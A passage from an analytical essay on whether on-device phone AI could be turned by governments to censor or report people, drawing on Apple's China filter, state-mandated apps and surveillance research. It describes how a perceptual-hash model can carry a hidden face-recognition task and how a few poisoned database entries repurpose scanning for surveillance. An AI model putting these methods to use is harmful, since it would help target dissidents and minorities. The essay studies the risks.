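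DoNews' *苹果为国行Apple Intelligence启动本地化部署* (2026) words the same finding differently. It says the phone uploads data only in anonymous, aggregated form "依法", or as the law requires, using a Chinese verb that often means reporting to a superior or an authority. That verb would suggest that the government receives the data, but DoNews labels the item as the automatic output of an AI model, so the word choice is poor evidence.

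How much an aggregate could reveal depends on how detailed it is. Officials would learn very little from a national total of blocked requests. They could use daily totals for each city and topic to see where interest in a banned subject was growing, without identifying anyone. In a small town, a count of one might come close to identifying a person. None of these accounts includes a statement from Apple about which totals it collects, or evidence that the phone reports individuals.

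Requests to Qwen carry a more ordinary risk because they go to Alibaba's servers, and users can sign in with a Qwen account, which ties their questions to them. MacDailyNews also reports that cloud requests in China go through local servers instead of Private Cloud Compute, the system Apple uses elsewhere. A Chinese company holding such records would have to comply with a lawful demand from the Chinese police. On present evidence, an owner worried about being reported therefore has more reason to be careful with the optional chatbot than with the features that run on the phone.

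The four questions have very different answers for the assistant that is unavailable in Europe, the filter in China, and a version of that filter that nobody has shown to exist.

| Question | Siri AI missing in the EU | Filter reported on Chinese iPhones | Same filter with reporting added (hypothetical) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does it do? | Withholds a product | Withholds or changes what the AI produces | Reports the person who made the request |
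| What does it target? | No opinion, person or group | Banned content, including political content | Individuals, because of what they write |
| Does the law meet human rights standards? | Broadly, yes | No, where it bans peaceful criticism | No, where it punishes peaceful criticism |
| Do users know? | Yes | Reportedly not | Probably not |

On this reading, Apple's filter is a tool of repression when it removes peaceful political speech, but ordinary compliance when it removes, for example, instructions for making explosives. The same policy file could contain both kinds of rule. The judgement also depends on whether Bloomberg described the filter accurately. Apple's announcement, the July registration and the text in the test software are documented, but none of them lists the blocked topics or gives an example of a request that the filter stopped.

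### Whether a vendor should comply

The case for complying begins with the idea that companies shouldn't choose which laws apply to them. Few people would want Apple to decide which European privacy laws to obey. A company that sells in a country benefits from its courts, roads and customers, and if it followed only the laws it liked, it would have a power over that country that nobody there had granted it. A vendor can think a law is bad, argue against it in public and still conclude that the people who live under it should be the ones to change it.

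Leaving could also make users worse off. If Apple stopped selling phones in China, its customers would buy from Huawei, Xiaomi or another company on the same July list, whose AI also needs the Chinese government's approval. They would face about as much censorship and lose whatever protection Apple's design gave them, including the processing of requests on the phone. They would also lose useful features unrelated to politics, such as live translation during phone calls.

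Critics reply that a company that builds, delivers and maintains a filter is taking part in censorship, whatever it thinks of the law. Every company could say that a rival would do the work anyway, and if that excused each of them, a government could have several companies build its censorship without any of them being responsible. A vendor may also bring users' trust, which the government could not easily get elsewhere. People trust a phone partly because of its maker's reputation for privacy, so a filter inside it is less likely to make them wary.

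One concession can also lead to another. The Human Rights Foundation points out that Apple had already removed messaging apps and apps for getting around censorship from its Chinese App Store. Once a company has the staff, the software and the habit of meeting one government's demands, it is harder for it to tell the next government that it can't do the same. This is a prediction about what other governments will ask for, and the Chinese case alone can't confirm it.

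Apple's conduct weakens the idea that a vendor must either comply or leave. For about two years it sold iPhones in China without Apple Intelligence, and the first release still omits Siri AI and the image generator Image Playground. Apple could have kept selling the phones without the AI. The drawback would have been commercial. Reuters noted that observers had cited the missing features as one reason for weak sales. Anyone defending the release on grounds of users' welfare therefore has to show that a censored assistant is better for people than no assistant from Apple, not just that an iPhone is better than no iPhone.

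That is plausible for translation and photo editing, which an owner can use for purposes unrelated to politics. It is less plausible for news summaries or answers about history, where a person unaware of the filter may trust the result too much. A vendor could release the first kind of feature and hold back the second. It could also show a short notice wherever the filter had removed something, unless the law forbade that. If the law allows such notices and the vendor leaves them out, it can't defend the secrecy as obedience to the law.

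The argument for complying is weakest when a system reports people. An owner who gets a censored answer from Apple would probably have got a similar one from Huawei, and can still look for the information elsewhere. An owner whose phone reports a message to the police may go to prison because of it. A rival's phone might have reported the same message, but that would not reduce the harm to the owner, and the vendor would still have supplied the evidence.

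## From detecting content to singling out people

The second premise is that someone could use a phone's AI to target people as well as content. Most phones have a single owner, so a phone that reports a banned picture usually also reveals who has it. A search can also start from the person, using their face, their ethnicity or the apps they have installed. Chinese authorities have done much of this with cameras, databases and police apps, and researchers have tested other parts in laboratories. None of these cases involves a phone vendor changing its on-device AI for one region, so they are evidence only of what the technology can do.

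### Dissidents and banned files

Police in Urumqi, the capital of China's Xinjiang region, have searched residents' phones for banned files. Xinjiang is the homeland of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. Human Rights Watch's *China Phone Search Program Tramples Uyghur Rights* (2023) analyses a leaked list of about 50,000 files that the police considered "violent and terrorist". Some showed beheadings, but others were Quran readings, wedding songs, a documentary about the Tiananmen Square massacre and two episodes of a travel show that referred to the conflict in Syria. Over nine months in 2017 and 2018, an app that police forced residents to install checked 1.2 million phones for banned files and found matches on about 1,400.

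Of the roughly 1,000 different files that matched, 57 percent were common religious material and 4 percent called for violence. Sharing such a file could lead to prison. One Uyghur told Human Rights Watch about a 60-year-old fellow detainee who had sent his daughter a recording of a religious teaching, which she passed to a friend. The father was sentenced to six years and the daughter to three.

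The app looked only for exact copies, so re-saving a video at a different size would have hidden it. A perceptual hash would probably still match the video, and a classifier might recognise a new recording of the same sermon. AI would make such searches harder to evade and extend them to material the police had never seen.

A careful dissident can keep banned files off their own phone, but it is much harder to stay out of other people's photos.

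### Hidden face recognition

*Deep perceptual hashing algorithms with hidden dual purpose* (Jain, Creţu and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a system for finding copies of illegal images could also secretly search for one person. The researchers trained ten ordinary image-matching models and ten with a second task, recognising a particular person's face. Each of the second ten had a different target, picked at random from a public collection of photographs. The researchers then tested the models on photos of the targets that were not used in training.

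| Median result | Ordinary models | Models with a hidden target |
|---|---|---|
| Copied images found | 49.5% | 49.3% |
| Copy matches that were correct | 90.2% | 90.7% |
| New photos of the target flagged | 1.2% | 67.2% |
| Wrong matches to the target, per million photos | 5.7 | 82.7 |

The hidden task did not make the models noticeably worse at their stated task. It also did not turn them into general face recognisers, since they almost never matched new photos of anyone else to earlier photos of the same person. Results varied considerably between targets. A single model that had to recognise all ten people still flagged 51 percent of their new photos. Reducing the number of training photos of the target from 100 to 25 lowered the share of new photos flagged for one person from 67 to 35 percent.

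The face recognition did nothing until somebody added a matching entry to the database of forbidden images. One added image was often enough, and the researchers could make it look like ordinary illegal material to anyone checking the database. A vendor could therefore install the same model in every country and send the extra entry to only one of them. The vendor might not know about the face recognition, because in this scenario the attacker is whoever supplies the model, perhaps a government agency put in charge of it by law.

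The attacker needs control over the model and its threshold, the ability to add a few images to the database, photos of the target, a small stock of illegal images and access to whatever the phones flag. Apple's nudity warnings don't meet these conditions, because Apple supplies the model and ordinarily learns nothing about the results. A government that required scanning, appointed an agency to provide the software and had all matches sent to the police would meet most of them. Jain and colleagues concede that an auditor who had photos of the target and knew to look for that person could find the hidden function.

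If people in one country share 100 million photos of faces a day, then at 82.7 errors per million the model would wrongly match about 8,300 of them to its target, who might appear in only a few. But an attacker who receives the flagged photos can run them through a stronger face recogniser on a server and discard most of the mistakes, so the phones only have to narrow 100 million photos down to several thousand.

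### Watching a place through other people's photos

In *Re-purposing Perceptual Hashing based Client Side Scanning for Physical Surveillance*, Hooda, Labunets and colleagues (2022) examined whether an attacker could monitor a place by making phones flag the photos visitors took there. They changed the database without changing the model. If the system also reports whose phone each photo came from, the attacker learns who was there. Face recognition could then identify other people in the pictures.

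The researchers tested Apple's NeuralHash and PDQ, a perceptual hash from Facebook, on photos of six places. Four were tourist sights, including Stonehenge and the Lennon Wall in Czechia, and two were ordinary rooms. Pictures of animals stood in for illegal images. After the researchers altered the equivalent of 5 percent of a 100,000-entry database, the system flagged more than 40 percent of the photos taken at the target places. When they could photograph the place beforehand, the rates were 72 percent with NeuralHash and 43 percent with PDQ. Moving the furniture or changing the lighting reduced the success rate but did not stop the surveillance.

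This attacker is a government agency or an insider at the company running the system. They must be able to submit images to the organisation that maintains the database, get them past its checks and see the photos that phones flag. Altering 5 percent of the database meant inserting 5,000 images, whereas Jain and colleagues often needed only one entry. With 1,000 images, the success rate fell to 15 percent.

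The experiment's settings also favoured the attacker. About 1 percent of harmless images matched the database, so a phone holding 2,000 innocent photos would produce around 20 false matches. The experiment accepted near matches between fingerprints, whereas Apple's 2021 plan called for exact matches and for more than one organisation to vet the database entries. But Hooda and colleagues found that settings strict enough to prevent the surveillance would have cut NeuralHash's detection of altered illegal images from 40 percent to 2 percent, because the scanner relies on the same tolerance to match edited abuse images and new photos of a room.

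Both experiments predate the general-purpose models now on phones. Jain and colleagues suspected that their model's limited capacity explained part of the drop from 67 to 51 percent with ten targets. A larger model might therefore recognize more faces, though a test with ten people can't show how many. More recent work extends the idea of a hidden second task to cloud servers. *The Provenance-Privacy Paradox* (2026) describes a program that develops a user's photo as promised while also using it to train a model. If the approved list included that program, users could not detect the training from the system's security check or the finished photo. The paper supports this claim with a formal argument rather than an experiment.

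### Recognising Uyghur faces

A government can find members of a minority without knowing their names, because software can sort faces by apparent ethnicity. Recognising an individual is a different task, and software built for it would not gain this ability by accident. Healy (2021), in *Uyghur Surveillance & Ethnicity Detection Analytics in China*, explains that a company has to build it separately, from thousands of Uyghur faces that people have labelled by hand.

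In January 2018 the Chinese technology company Huawei tested face recognition software from another Chinese firm, Megvii, on its own video equipment. IPVM, a surveillance research firm, found the test report on Huawei's website and described it in *Huawei / Megvii Uyghur Alarms* (2020). The report lists a "Uyghur alarm" among the basic functions that passed. Huawei told IPVM that this was "simply a test and it has not seen real-world application". Megvii said it did not design its products to target ethnic groups, and China's Foreign Ministry called IPVM's story "purely slander", but none of them explained why the function was in the report.

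Other companies went beyond testing. In a 2019 document, Dahua, a large maker of security cameras, said its policing software gave "real-time Uyghur warnings". Its competitor Hikvision advertised a camera that could identify Uyghurs. Healy also cites patents from several firms, but a patent shows only that a company had the idea. Purchasing documents are better evidence of demand. Authorities in Yulin and Suqian, cities thousands of kilometres from Xinjiang, asked suppliers for systems that could pick out Uyghurs. The Xinjiang government denies targeting any ethnicity.

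Most of this software was for surveillance cameras, but Alibaba offered a version for content moderation. A guide for programmers on the company's website said its cloud service could detect whether a face was Uyghur, and the service could flag such pictures for review or removal. Alibaba now supplies AI for Chinese iPhones. Nothing links the older feature to that work, but the feature shows that one product can both filter content and detect ethnicity.

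Kang (2025) gives an example closer to personal devices in *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China’s surveillance state brick by brick*, an Associated Press investigation. In 2019 the American computer maker Dell and a Chinese surveillance firm promoted a "military-grade" laptop with "all-race recognition". A laptop could evidently do this seven years ago, so limited computing power is unlikely to stop anyone from putting an ethnicity classifier on a phone today.

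### Language, religion and apps as stand-ins

Software can often single out members of a group without recognizing faces, by checking for a trait that is common in the group and rare outside it, such as a language, a religious text or an app. Phones already store many such traits, and a vendor's ordinary rules may use some of them, as Apple's message filters do with language and region. A policy file could likewise apply only to phones with a Uyghur keyboard.

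Commercial Chinese models handle minority languages badly because those languages have too few speakers to justify the expense, according to the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's report *The party's AI* (2025). The state is funding work to close this gap. A laboratory that the Ministry of Education established in Beijing in 2023 develops language models for Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean, and one of its main research areas is using them to analyse public opinion among those minorities. It plans a "public-opinion prevention and control platform" that would analyse posts and give early warnings. Improving how a phone's AI handles Uyghur would give Uyghur speakers better translation, but it would also make their private messages easier to classify.

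The laboratory also collects material from countries along China's overseas trade and infrastructure routes. ASPI counts more than a million Uyghur speakers in Central Asia and Turkey. A rule based on language could reach them, unlike one based on location in China.

Officials can use an app to single out people even when the app has nothing to do with ethnicity or politics. Zapya sends files between phones without an internet connection, and its developer encouraged people to use it to share the Quran. ICIJ's *How China Targets Uighurs ‘One by One’ for Using a Mobile App* describes a leaked bulletin from June 2017 in which Xinjiang's security chief, Zhu Hailun, counted more than 1.8 million Uyghur users and told officials to investigate them "one by one". Officials were to send anyone they could not clear of suspicion for "concentrated training", meaning detention. The Chinese government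 called the leaked documents a fabrication.

Xinjiang had nearly 11 million Uyghurs, so about one in six used Zapya. Having the app on a phone was almost worthless as a sign of terrorism, but it may have been a fair sign that the owner was Muslim. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) found no indication that Zapya's developer had cooperated, and the documents did not show how officials got the data.

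Traits that weakly indicate membership in a group become much stronger indicators in combination. In a hypothetical country, a minority makes up 5 percent of phone owners. Sixty percent of the minority and 2 percent of everyone else use a certain keyboard, and the same percentages use a certain prayer app. Among owners with the keyboard, 61 percent belong to the minority. If keyboard and app use are unrelated within each group, 98 percent of owners with both belong to the minority. But searching for both identifies only 36 percent of the minority, while searching for the keyboard alone identifies 60 percent.

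Officials in Xinjiang have combined traits in a similar way. Kang reports that they often rated residents on a 100-point scale and deducted points for growing a beard, being between 15 and 55 years old, or being Uyghur.

### Searching one suspect or everyone

When police search a suspect's phone under a warrant, they already have a reason to suspect that person. A judge decides whether the reason is good enough and usually limits what the police may look for. Scanning every phone puts the search first and uses it to find suspects. The people it singles out may have given no reason for suspicion before the scan, although supporters can point out that a machine does the looking and that most owners will never hear from the police.

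The difference also affects how often a flag is right. Suppose a country has 10 million phones and 5,000 of their owners are targets. A classifier detects 90 percent of the targets and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else:

- Correct flags: 5,000 × 0.9 = 4,500
- Wrong flags: 9,995,000 × 0.001 = 9,995, or about 10,000
- Share of flagged owners who are targets: 4,500 ÷ 14,495 = 31 percent

The classifier is right about 99.9 percent of innocent owners, yet more than two-thirds of the people it flags are innocent, because innocent owners far outnumber targets. If police used it on 1,000 people they already had good reason to suspect, and half of those were targets, it would correctly flag 450 people and wrongly flag 0.5 innocent people on average.

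The result for the whole country depends heavily on the false-alarm rate.

| False-alarm rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flagged owners who are targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4,500 | 99,950 | 4% |
| 0.1% | 4,500 | 9,995 | 31% |
| 0.01% | 4,500 | About 1,000 | 82% |

These figures are for a single scan. If the phone checked new material every day and each check carried an independent 0.1 percent risk of error, about three in ten innocent owners would be falsely flagged at least once within a year.

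The supposed targets can be rare, as they were in Urumqi. Files calling for violence turned up on 4 percent of the 1,400 flagged phones, or about 56 phones out of 1.2 million. The true number may be higher, because Human Rights Watch could not identify some of the files on nearly half of the flagged phones.

Where the law criminalizes parts of ordinary life, a more accurate classifier would lead to more arrests of people who have harmed nobody. A correct flag means only that the device's owner fits a category somebody chose. Where it is a crime to own a religious recording, flagging someone who has one counts as a correct detection. Where gay sex is a crime, a private photo of a couple may be evidence.

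This weakens a common defence of AI for fighting crime. *SCRIPTMIND* (2026) presents language models that look for signs of a scam in conversations. It considers whether others could misuse the underlying data for surveillance, and argues that privacy laws prevent the police, telecom companies and social media platforms from monitoring people without authorisation. That is a reasonable answer where courts enforce such laws, but it offers little protection where another law authorises the monitoring. A model that can follow a fraudster's approach to a victim might also learn to follow the planning of a protest.

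### Whether false alarms make the tool useless

A tool that is wrong about two-thirds of the people it flags might seem useless, because each flag takes police time and close surveillance is expensive. Chinese police spent about $37,000 to stop one farming family from petitioning the government about the seizure of its land, according to Kang. At that price, dealing with 10,000 wrongly flagged owners would cost $370 million. A government might do better to use informants or follow the people it already suspects.

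The usual reply is that a repressive state may not mind the errors, and Xinjiang provides strong evidence for this. Police there used the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a system that combined records from many sources and flagged people as suspicious. Its use shows how officials treated people flagged by a machine, although it was not AI on personal devices. In less than a week in June 2017, it flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang. After checking them, the authorities detained 706 as criminals and sent 15,683 to "education and training", according to The Irish Times' *China Cables*. Together, these two groups made up about two-thirds of those flagged.

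The high proportion doesn't mean the system was accurate. *Secret documents reveal how China mass detention camps work* (Los Angeles Times, 2019) notes that many of the detainees had done nothing, and the stated purpose was "to prevent problems before they happen". According to ASPI, early versions of the platform misidentified people, yet police had orders to follow it without question. Nureli Abliz, an engineer who had worked for the Xinjiang government, told Kang that officials would rather "grab thousands of innocents" than risk missing one criminal. Officials also set arrest quotas, which police could fill with misidentified people.

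False alarms can even be useful to such a government. People who know that an innocent photo might bring the police to their door may stop taking photos at demonstrations or delete religious recordings. *Censorship Chokepoints* (2025) argues that the threat of surveillance on people's own devices can deter them in this way, which makes it a form of control that takes few resources. The government can also choose responses that take fewer resources than detention, such as stopping flagged people from buying train tickets.

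But even in Xinjiang, some errors mattered to the people running the system. Leaked emails that Kang examined show engineers hurrying to fix a software bug that had marked hundreds of people as high-risk, so that the authorities could release them. Errors would matter more in a country where courts release people for lack of evidence or where newspapers report wrongful arrests.

Wrong flags would also matter to any government trying to find one particular person. If the police want to catch an opposition leader who is about to leave the country, 10,000 wrong flags will delay them, even if they care little about the people flagged. They would need a second check, such as a better face recogniser on a server or officers looking through the photos. A server could do this cheaply, but using officers would bring back some of the labour that automatic scanning saves.

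## What states already do with software on personal devices

The third premise is that some governments would want to turn the AI on people's devices against its users, even though these governments have other tools. The best evidence is the software that governments have already required on phones and computers. China, North Korea, Russia and India have all imposed such requirements, with very different results.

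### China's Green Dam filter

On 19 May 2009, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology told computer makers that every new PC sold in the country after 1 July had to come with a filter called Green Dam Youth Escort. The Chinese company Jinhui had written it, and the government paid 40 million yuan for a one-year contract. Its stated purpose was to protect children from harmful content.

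Green Dam was free to download, so outsiders could test it before the deadline. In *Analysis of the Green Dam Censorware System* (2009), Wolchok, Yao and Halderman decrypted its word lists and found obscenities and political phrases, including references to Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement. Green Dam monitored what people typed in various programs and closed the one they were using when it found a listed phrase. OpenNet Initiative's *China's Green Dam* describes tests in which typing the address of a Falun Gong website shut down Notepad, a text editor. Once such an address was in the browser's history, typing its first letter could close the whole browser.

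Green Dam also contained an early form of AI, image-recognition code that looked for nudity. It reportedly flagged large areas of skin colour, except in close-ups of faces. The OpenNet testers visited many pornography sites, but the only picture they saw it block was a photograph of a face in a news article.

After an update in June, the program still blocked political and religious content in OpenNet's tests but no longer blocked pornography. OpenNet thought this was probably a mistake, and Wolchok and colleagues found a likely cause. Jinhui had copied some of its lists of banned sites from an American product, and the update switched those lists off. The update also blocked a site with instructions for resetting Green Dam's password. OpenNet warned that updates could change the filtering without the user being told, although Wolchok and colleagues found that automatic filter updates were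 off by default.

According to *China backs down from requirement for Web filter* (McDonald, 2009), the government backed down on 30 June, the day before the deadline, under pressure at home and abroad. That August the minister responsible said the plan had "not been thoughtful enough" (Graham-Harrison, 2009, *Q+A-China's backdown over Internet filter plans*). Schools and internet cafés were still to get the software.

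### Jingwang Weishi in Xinjiang

In 2017 the authorities in Xinjiang began requiring residents to install an Android app called Jingwang Weishi, and police checked phones in the street to enforce this, according to Radio Free Asia's *Uyghurs in China Forced to Install Surveillance App*.

Researchers working for the Open Technology Fund, an American programme that supports internet freedom, obtained the app through a QR code and took it apart. The version they studied, from autumn 2017, worked in four steps:

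1. It collected the phone's number, model, and hardware and SIM card identifiers.
2. It computed a digest of each photo, recording, video and text file in the phone's shared storage, covering 19 file types.
3. It compared these digests with a list of banned files stored on the phone.
4. It sent the identifiers and the details of any matching files to a server, and told the owner to delete the files.

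Whenever the owner opened the app or switched back to it, it checked the server for additions to the list, so officials could ban a new recording without changing the program. The researchers found no hidden back door, and the app scanned only while it was on the screen. It had permission to start whenever the phone was switched on but didn't use that permission. It sent its reports unencrypted, so others on the network could read them too.

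Jingwang Weishi used no AI, but it reported people for files on their phones. None of these accounts covers whether or when the authorities stopped using it.

### North Korean phones

North Korea controls the whole operating system on its phones. Chinese manufacturers make the phones, and North Korean brands then install a modified version of Android, according to 38 North's *The Big Expansion of North Korea’s Cellular Sector* (2026). Outsiders know how the software works mainly from phones smuggled out of the country.

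Williams and Schiess's *Project Reveal* describes how North Korean smartphones use digital signatures to censor files. The phone signs photos its owner takes, and the government signs material it has approved. The phone deletes any media file, document or app that has neither signature. The first North Korean smartphones didn't have this system, but between 2012 and 2014 the authorities pushed owners to install a software upgrade that added it. The upgrade made phones that people already owned much less useful for watching foreign films. The authorities later moved the signature check deeper into the operating system, so that people could no longer get around it by opening a file in the web browser.

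The phones also take screenshots. An app called Trace Viewer shows owners when each one was taken, but on recent models they can't open or delete the pictures. A phone that the news organisation Daily NK smuggled out of North Korea in late 2024 took one every five minutes. *A smuggled North Korean smartphone reveals how the regime censors information* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the BBC examined this phone and found that it also altered what its owner typed. It changed "South Korea" to "puppet state" and replaced "oppa", a South Korean term for a boyfriend, with "comrade", displaying a warning that "oppa" was only for siblings.

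None of these functions needs AI, and the published descriptions don't mention any. The signature system and Trace Viewer were still in place in March 2026. 38 North says it is unclear what officials do with the screenshots, but thinks the app is meant to make people hesitate before doing anything forbidden. Owners know about the app, which helps it have that effect.

### Russia's Max messenger

Since September 2025, Russia has required every smartphone and tablet sold there to come with Max, a messaging app from the Russian company VK. It blocked the encrypted messenger Signal in 2024 and WhatsApp in February 2026, and began mass blocking of Telegram the following month. People increasingly need Max for public services, including enrolling a child in school.

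Max has no end-to-end encryption, so VK can read every message. The app also uploads the user's entire address book, including the names and numbers of people who have never used Max. These findings come from *The Max Messenger* (2026), a report by the digital security lab InterSecLab based on nine weeks of observation that spring. Max is difficult to study because it shuts down when it detects analysis tools and doesn't use standard web encryption, so the lab captured data inside the app just before it was encrypted.

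VK can also change what the app does for individual accounts by changing a setting on its own servers. This has the effect of a targeted update, without a new version of the app or any sign on the screen. The functions VK can turn on this way include transcribing voice messages and detecting VPNs, which people use to reach blocked websites.

Max may also contain an AI model that VK can change remotely. According to its code, the app passes live call audio to a model on the phone, which VK can replace from its servers without updating the app. Meduza's *You already know Russia’s Max messenger spies on users* (2026), based on an anonymous programmer's analysis, called the model a neural network for eavesdropping. Max dismissed the programmer's findings as fake and said it had no technical means of listening to calls, according to TechNadu's *Russian Researcher Alleges MAX App Includes Surveillance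 Features, VPN Detection Capabilities*. A model that removed background noise would also need live audio, so the model's access to calls doesn't prove eavesdropping.

Other claims about Max need similar care. In *Conspiracy Theories Are Eclipsing the Real Dangers of Russia’s Messaging App Max* (April 2026), Frenkel warned that urban legends about the app were distracting people from what it really did. The News International's *Russia’s Max app has powerful ‘backdoor’ to spy on users, researchers find* (2026) reports that later research led by Roya Ensafi of the University of Michigan found that Max can secretly take screenshots. Meduza's *Russia’s state-backed messaging app Max can secretly change how it surveils* (2026) mentions an inactive function for listing all the apps on a phone. InterSecLab adds that this function couldn't have worked in the version it tested, because Max doesn't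 request the necessary permission.

InterSecLab found no evidence that VK or the Russian state had used any of these capabilities against a particular person. Russian authorities deny that Max is a surveillance tool. Apple removed it from the App Store in June 2026, citing sanctions, according to CPJ's *Russian independent journalists fear MAX app, new online restrictions will hinder reporting* (2026). The requirement to pre-install Max was still in force when InterSecLab published its findings that September.

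### Sanchar Saathi and the risk of later updates

In 2025 India ordered phone makers to pre-install Sanchar Saathi, which it presented as a cybersecurity app. The app can block a stolen phone, but it can also access messages, calls, files, the camera and the microphone, according to the ACLU, an American civil liberties group. The order specified that the app "cannot be disabled or restricted". The order would also have required operating system vendors to install the app through ordinary system updates, so it could have reached phones people already owned.

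This would have been a compelled nationwide update. India withdrew the requirement after civil society groups, opposition politicians and the vendors objected, but the app had already become widespread.

The ACLU argues more broadly that anyone who has to install an app also has to accept its updates. Inspecting the first version therefore offers little protection. A government could introduce a harmless app for showing an identity card, then update it to report where people use it.

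Updates seem to have expanded what one North Korean app can do on a phone. Daily NK's *N. Korean smartphone app evolved from simple ID tool to permanent surveillance* compares two versions of a hidden program that gives each phone user an identification number. Version 1.0 ran only when another app needed to verify the user, and it sent a small amount of data by text message. Version 1.0.2 starts with the phone, runs constantly, connects to the national intranet and has permission to read and write files. This permission doesn't prove that the app copies anyone's files, but the app gained much more access while only the third part of its version number changed.

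The ACLU considers letting independent reviewers inspect, reject or modify each update as a safeguard. If the reviewers disagreed, people might end up with different versions to choose from. That would defeat the purpose of requiring everyone to run the same software, and a government that wanted surveillance would have little reason to allow it.

### No confirmed case of an AI model altered to report people

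The five cases differ in who supplied the software and in whether it used AI.

| Case | Supplier | AI on the device | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green Dam | Domestic company, for PCs from Chinese and foreign makers | Basic image recognition | Dropped for home PCs in 2009, kept for schools and internet cafés |
| Jingwang Weishi | The state | None | Unclear |
| North Korean phones | Domestic brands under state control, using Chinese-made phones | None known | Still in use in March 2026 |
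| Max | Domestic company | A model that receives call audio, purpose disputed | Still required in September 2026 |
| Sanchar Saathi | The state, through phone makers and foreign vendors | None known | Requirement withdrawn |

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of anyone changing an AI model on consumer devices in one country so that it reports dissidents or members of a minority. Jingwang Weishi reported people but had no AI. Max has a replaceable model, but nobody has shown that it reports anyone. Among foreign vendors, Apple reportedly filters its AI in China, and Xiaomi sent a list of political terms to phones in Europe, but there is no evidence in either case that the software reported anyone.

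The lack of a confirmed case is some evidence that such changes are rare, because researchers have found a good deal of other state software. They took apart Green Dam within weeks of the order, but they had the same program as everyone else. InterSecLab's researchers could observe only what Max did on their own accounts, and VK could have given a journalist's account different settings. A change made for a few people in one country could go unnoticed for a long time, so the lack of a known case is weaker evidence against targeted changes than against changes that affect everyone.

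### Whether states have easier means

The main objection to the third premise is that a repressive government would gain little from altering the AI on phones, because it can already watch people in simpler ways. Police can seize a dissident's phone or infect it with spyware, and they can use the network to watch a whole population. China's filtering system breaks connections when it detects banned keywords. Russia's SORM surveillance system probably gives the Federal Security Service access to data that Max stores, according to DFRLab's *The domestic Russian ‘super-app’ that could create cross-border security risks* (2026). Cure53, a security firm that examined the mobile app for Xinjiang's policing platform, notes that the platform gathered data on people, often without their knowledge.

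Face recognition cameras can identify people who leave their phones at home. The Taliban have installed more than 90,000 cameras in Kabul since returning to power, and officials say these have face recognition, according to the Human Rights Foundation (HRF). Police in Delhi scanned crowds at youth protests in 2026 from vans with face recognition cameras. In the Karaganda region of Kazakhstan, police sent a robot dog with the same technology to celebrations attended by more than 115,000 people. HRF reports that it flagged four people in two days, none of them accused of anything more serious than unpaid debts.

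Max is the strongest evidence for the objection. Russia has pushed people off encrypted messengers and towards Max, whose operator, VK, can read every message. VK already transcribes voice messages on its servers, where it could run a much larger AI model than a phone can hold, and it could change that model at any time without updating the app. For messages sent through Max, a model on the phone would add almost nothing.

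Software on a phone can read things that a server can't, such as encrypted WhatsApp messages and photos that nobody uploads. Russia dealt with encrypted messengers by blocking them, but a government unwilling to do that, perhaps because businesses depended on WhatsApp, would have more to gain from scanning on phones.

A compulsory app is also easier to avoid than a component of the operating system. InterSecLab advises people who need Max to keep it in a separate profile or on a second phone. These measures would not help against a change to the AI built into every phone on sale, because the second phone would have the changed AI too.

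Scanning on the device also costs the state little per person. The OpenNet Initiative pointed out in 2009 that analysing everyone's content in depth at a central point would have required huge investment or slowed the network, whereas Green Dam used the processing power of people's own computers. Manual searches also take far more of officers' time. An officer who checked 40 phones a day would need 30,000 working days to check the 1.2 million phones that the police app covered in Urumqi. An app can repeat the search every time the phone's owner opens it. Server costs have fallen since 2009, so the savings from on-device scanning now matter most for material that a server can't read.

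Most of these systems can't interpret what they find, and AI would remove that weakness. Green Dam closed a browser because somebody typed one letter. Jingwang Weishi missed any file that differed from the listed copy. A North Korean phone can replace "oppa", but it misses South Korean slang that isn't on its list. An AI model could recognise that slang from its context.

North Korea's screenshots show how much labour this could save. The country had 6.35 million mobile subscriptions in 2024. If half were for smartphones, each used for three hours a day, one screenshot every five minutes would produce about 114 million pictures daily. Checking them all at one picture a second would take nearly 4,000 officials working eight hours a day, even if the state had a way to collect them. A model on each phone could pick out the few that showed a foreign drama. North Korean phones may be too weak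 to run such a model. 38 North also found no app store through which the state could push updates, so people usually have to get new software at an exchange centre.

These governments sought control of personal devices even though they already had other ways to censor or monitor people. China ordered Green Dam when it already had one of the world's most advanced internet filtering systems. North Korea put screenshot software on phones that couldn't reach the internet. Russia required Max although it already had SORM.

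The cases favour the objection that governments don't need AI on the device. Governments that gained control of devices mostly relied on word lists, file digests, screenshots and servers that could read messages. Some chose these methods before phones could run capable models, but Russia made its choice in 2025. On-device AI would be most useful to governments in countries where encrypted messaging is still common and people trust their phones. In many of those countries, the government can't put its own software on every device and would need a law requiring Apple or Google to do it.

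## Laws in democracies that would require detection on devices

Britain is preparing a law that would require Apple and Google to detect and block certain images on phones, including phones people already own. The law aims to protect children from sexual abuse, and none of the proposals covers political content. Critics fear that the software would still make repression easier, either under a later British government or in countries that copied the idea.

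### The British proposals

Lord Nash, a Conservative former minister, tried to add a detection requirement to two bills in the UK House of Lords. His amendment to one of them, the *Children's Wellbeing and Schools Bill*, would have covered every smartphone and tablet supplied for use in the UK, whatever the owner's age. Each would have needed "tamper-proof system software" that was "highly effective" at preventing people from recording, sending or viewing child sexual abuse material, including livestreams. Owners can't remove or disable tamper-proof software, so an abuser couldn't switch it off, but nor could anyone else if a later update changed what it looked for.

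The other amendment, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, used almost the same words but added a privacy rule that the software must be unable to send data off the device or identify its user. Nash withdrew this amendment in March 2026, after a minister promised more work on whether the technology was feasible. His similar attempts in the Lords also failed, according to Bergmann's *Großbritannien* (2026).

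The UK government's own plan covers fewer people but a broader category of image. On 8 June 2026 it gave companies such as Apple and Google three months to stop children from taking, sharing or viewing any nude image on a phone or tablet. *New plans to stop children taking, sharing or viewing nude images* applies this to devices already in use as well as new ones, so a law enforcing it would in practice compel companies to update existing devices. Adults could turn the blocking off by proving their age. The government threatened to pass a law that included fines if companies did nothing, and was considering criminal liability for their executives as a last resort.

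Apple had already introduced age checks in Britain and turned on its nudity warnings for anyone not verified as an adult. But the warnings didn't cover the camera, search or other companies' messaging apps. By September, both companies had made progress on blocking nude images on children's devices instead of blurring them. In *Lisa Nandy's statement on protecting children online*, the culture secretary called their proposals a step in the right direction, but said they did not "meet the scale of this crisis" and promised legislation. The UK government's *UK to have world's strongest online child safety laws* gives three principles for it:

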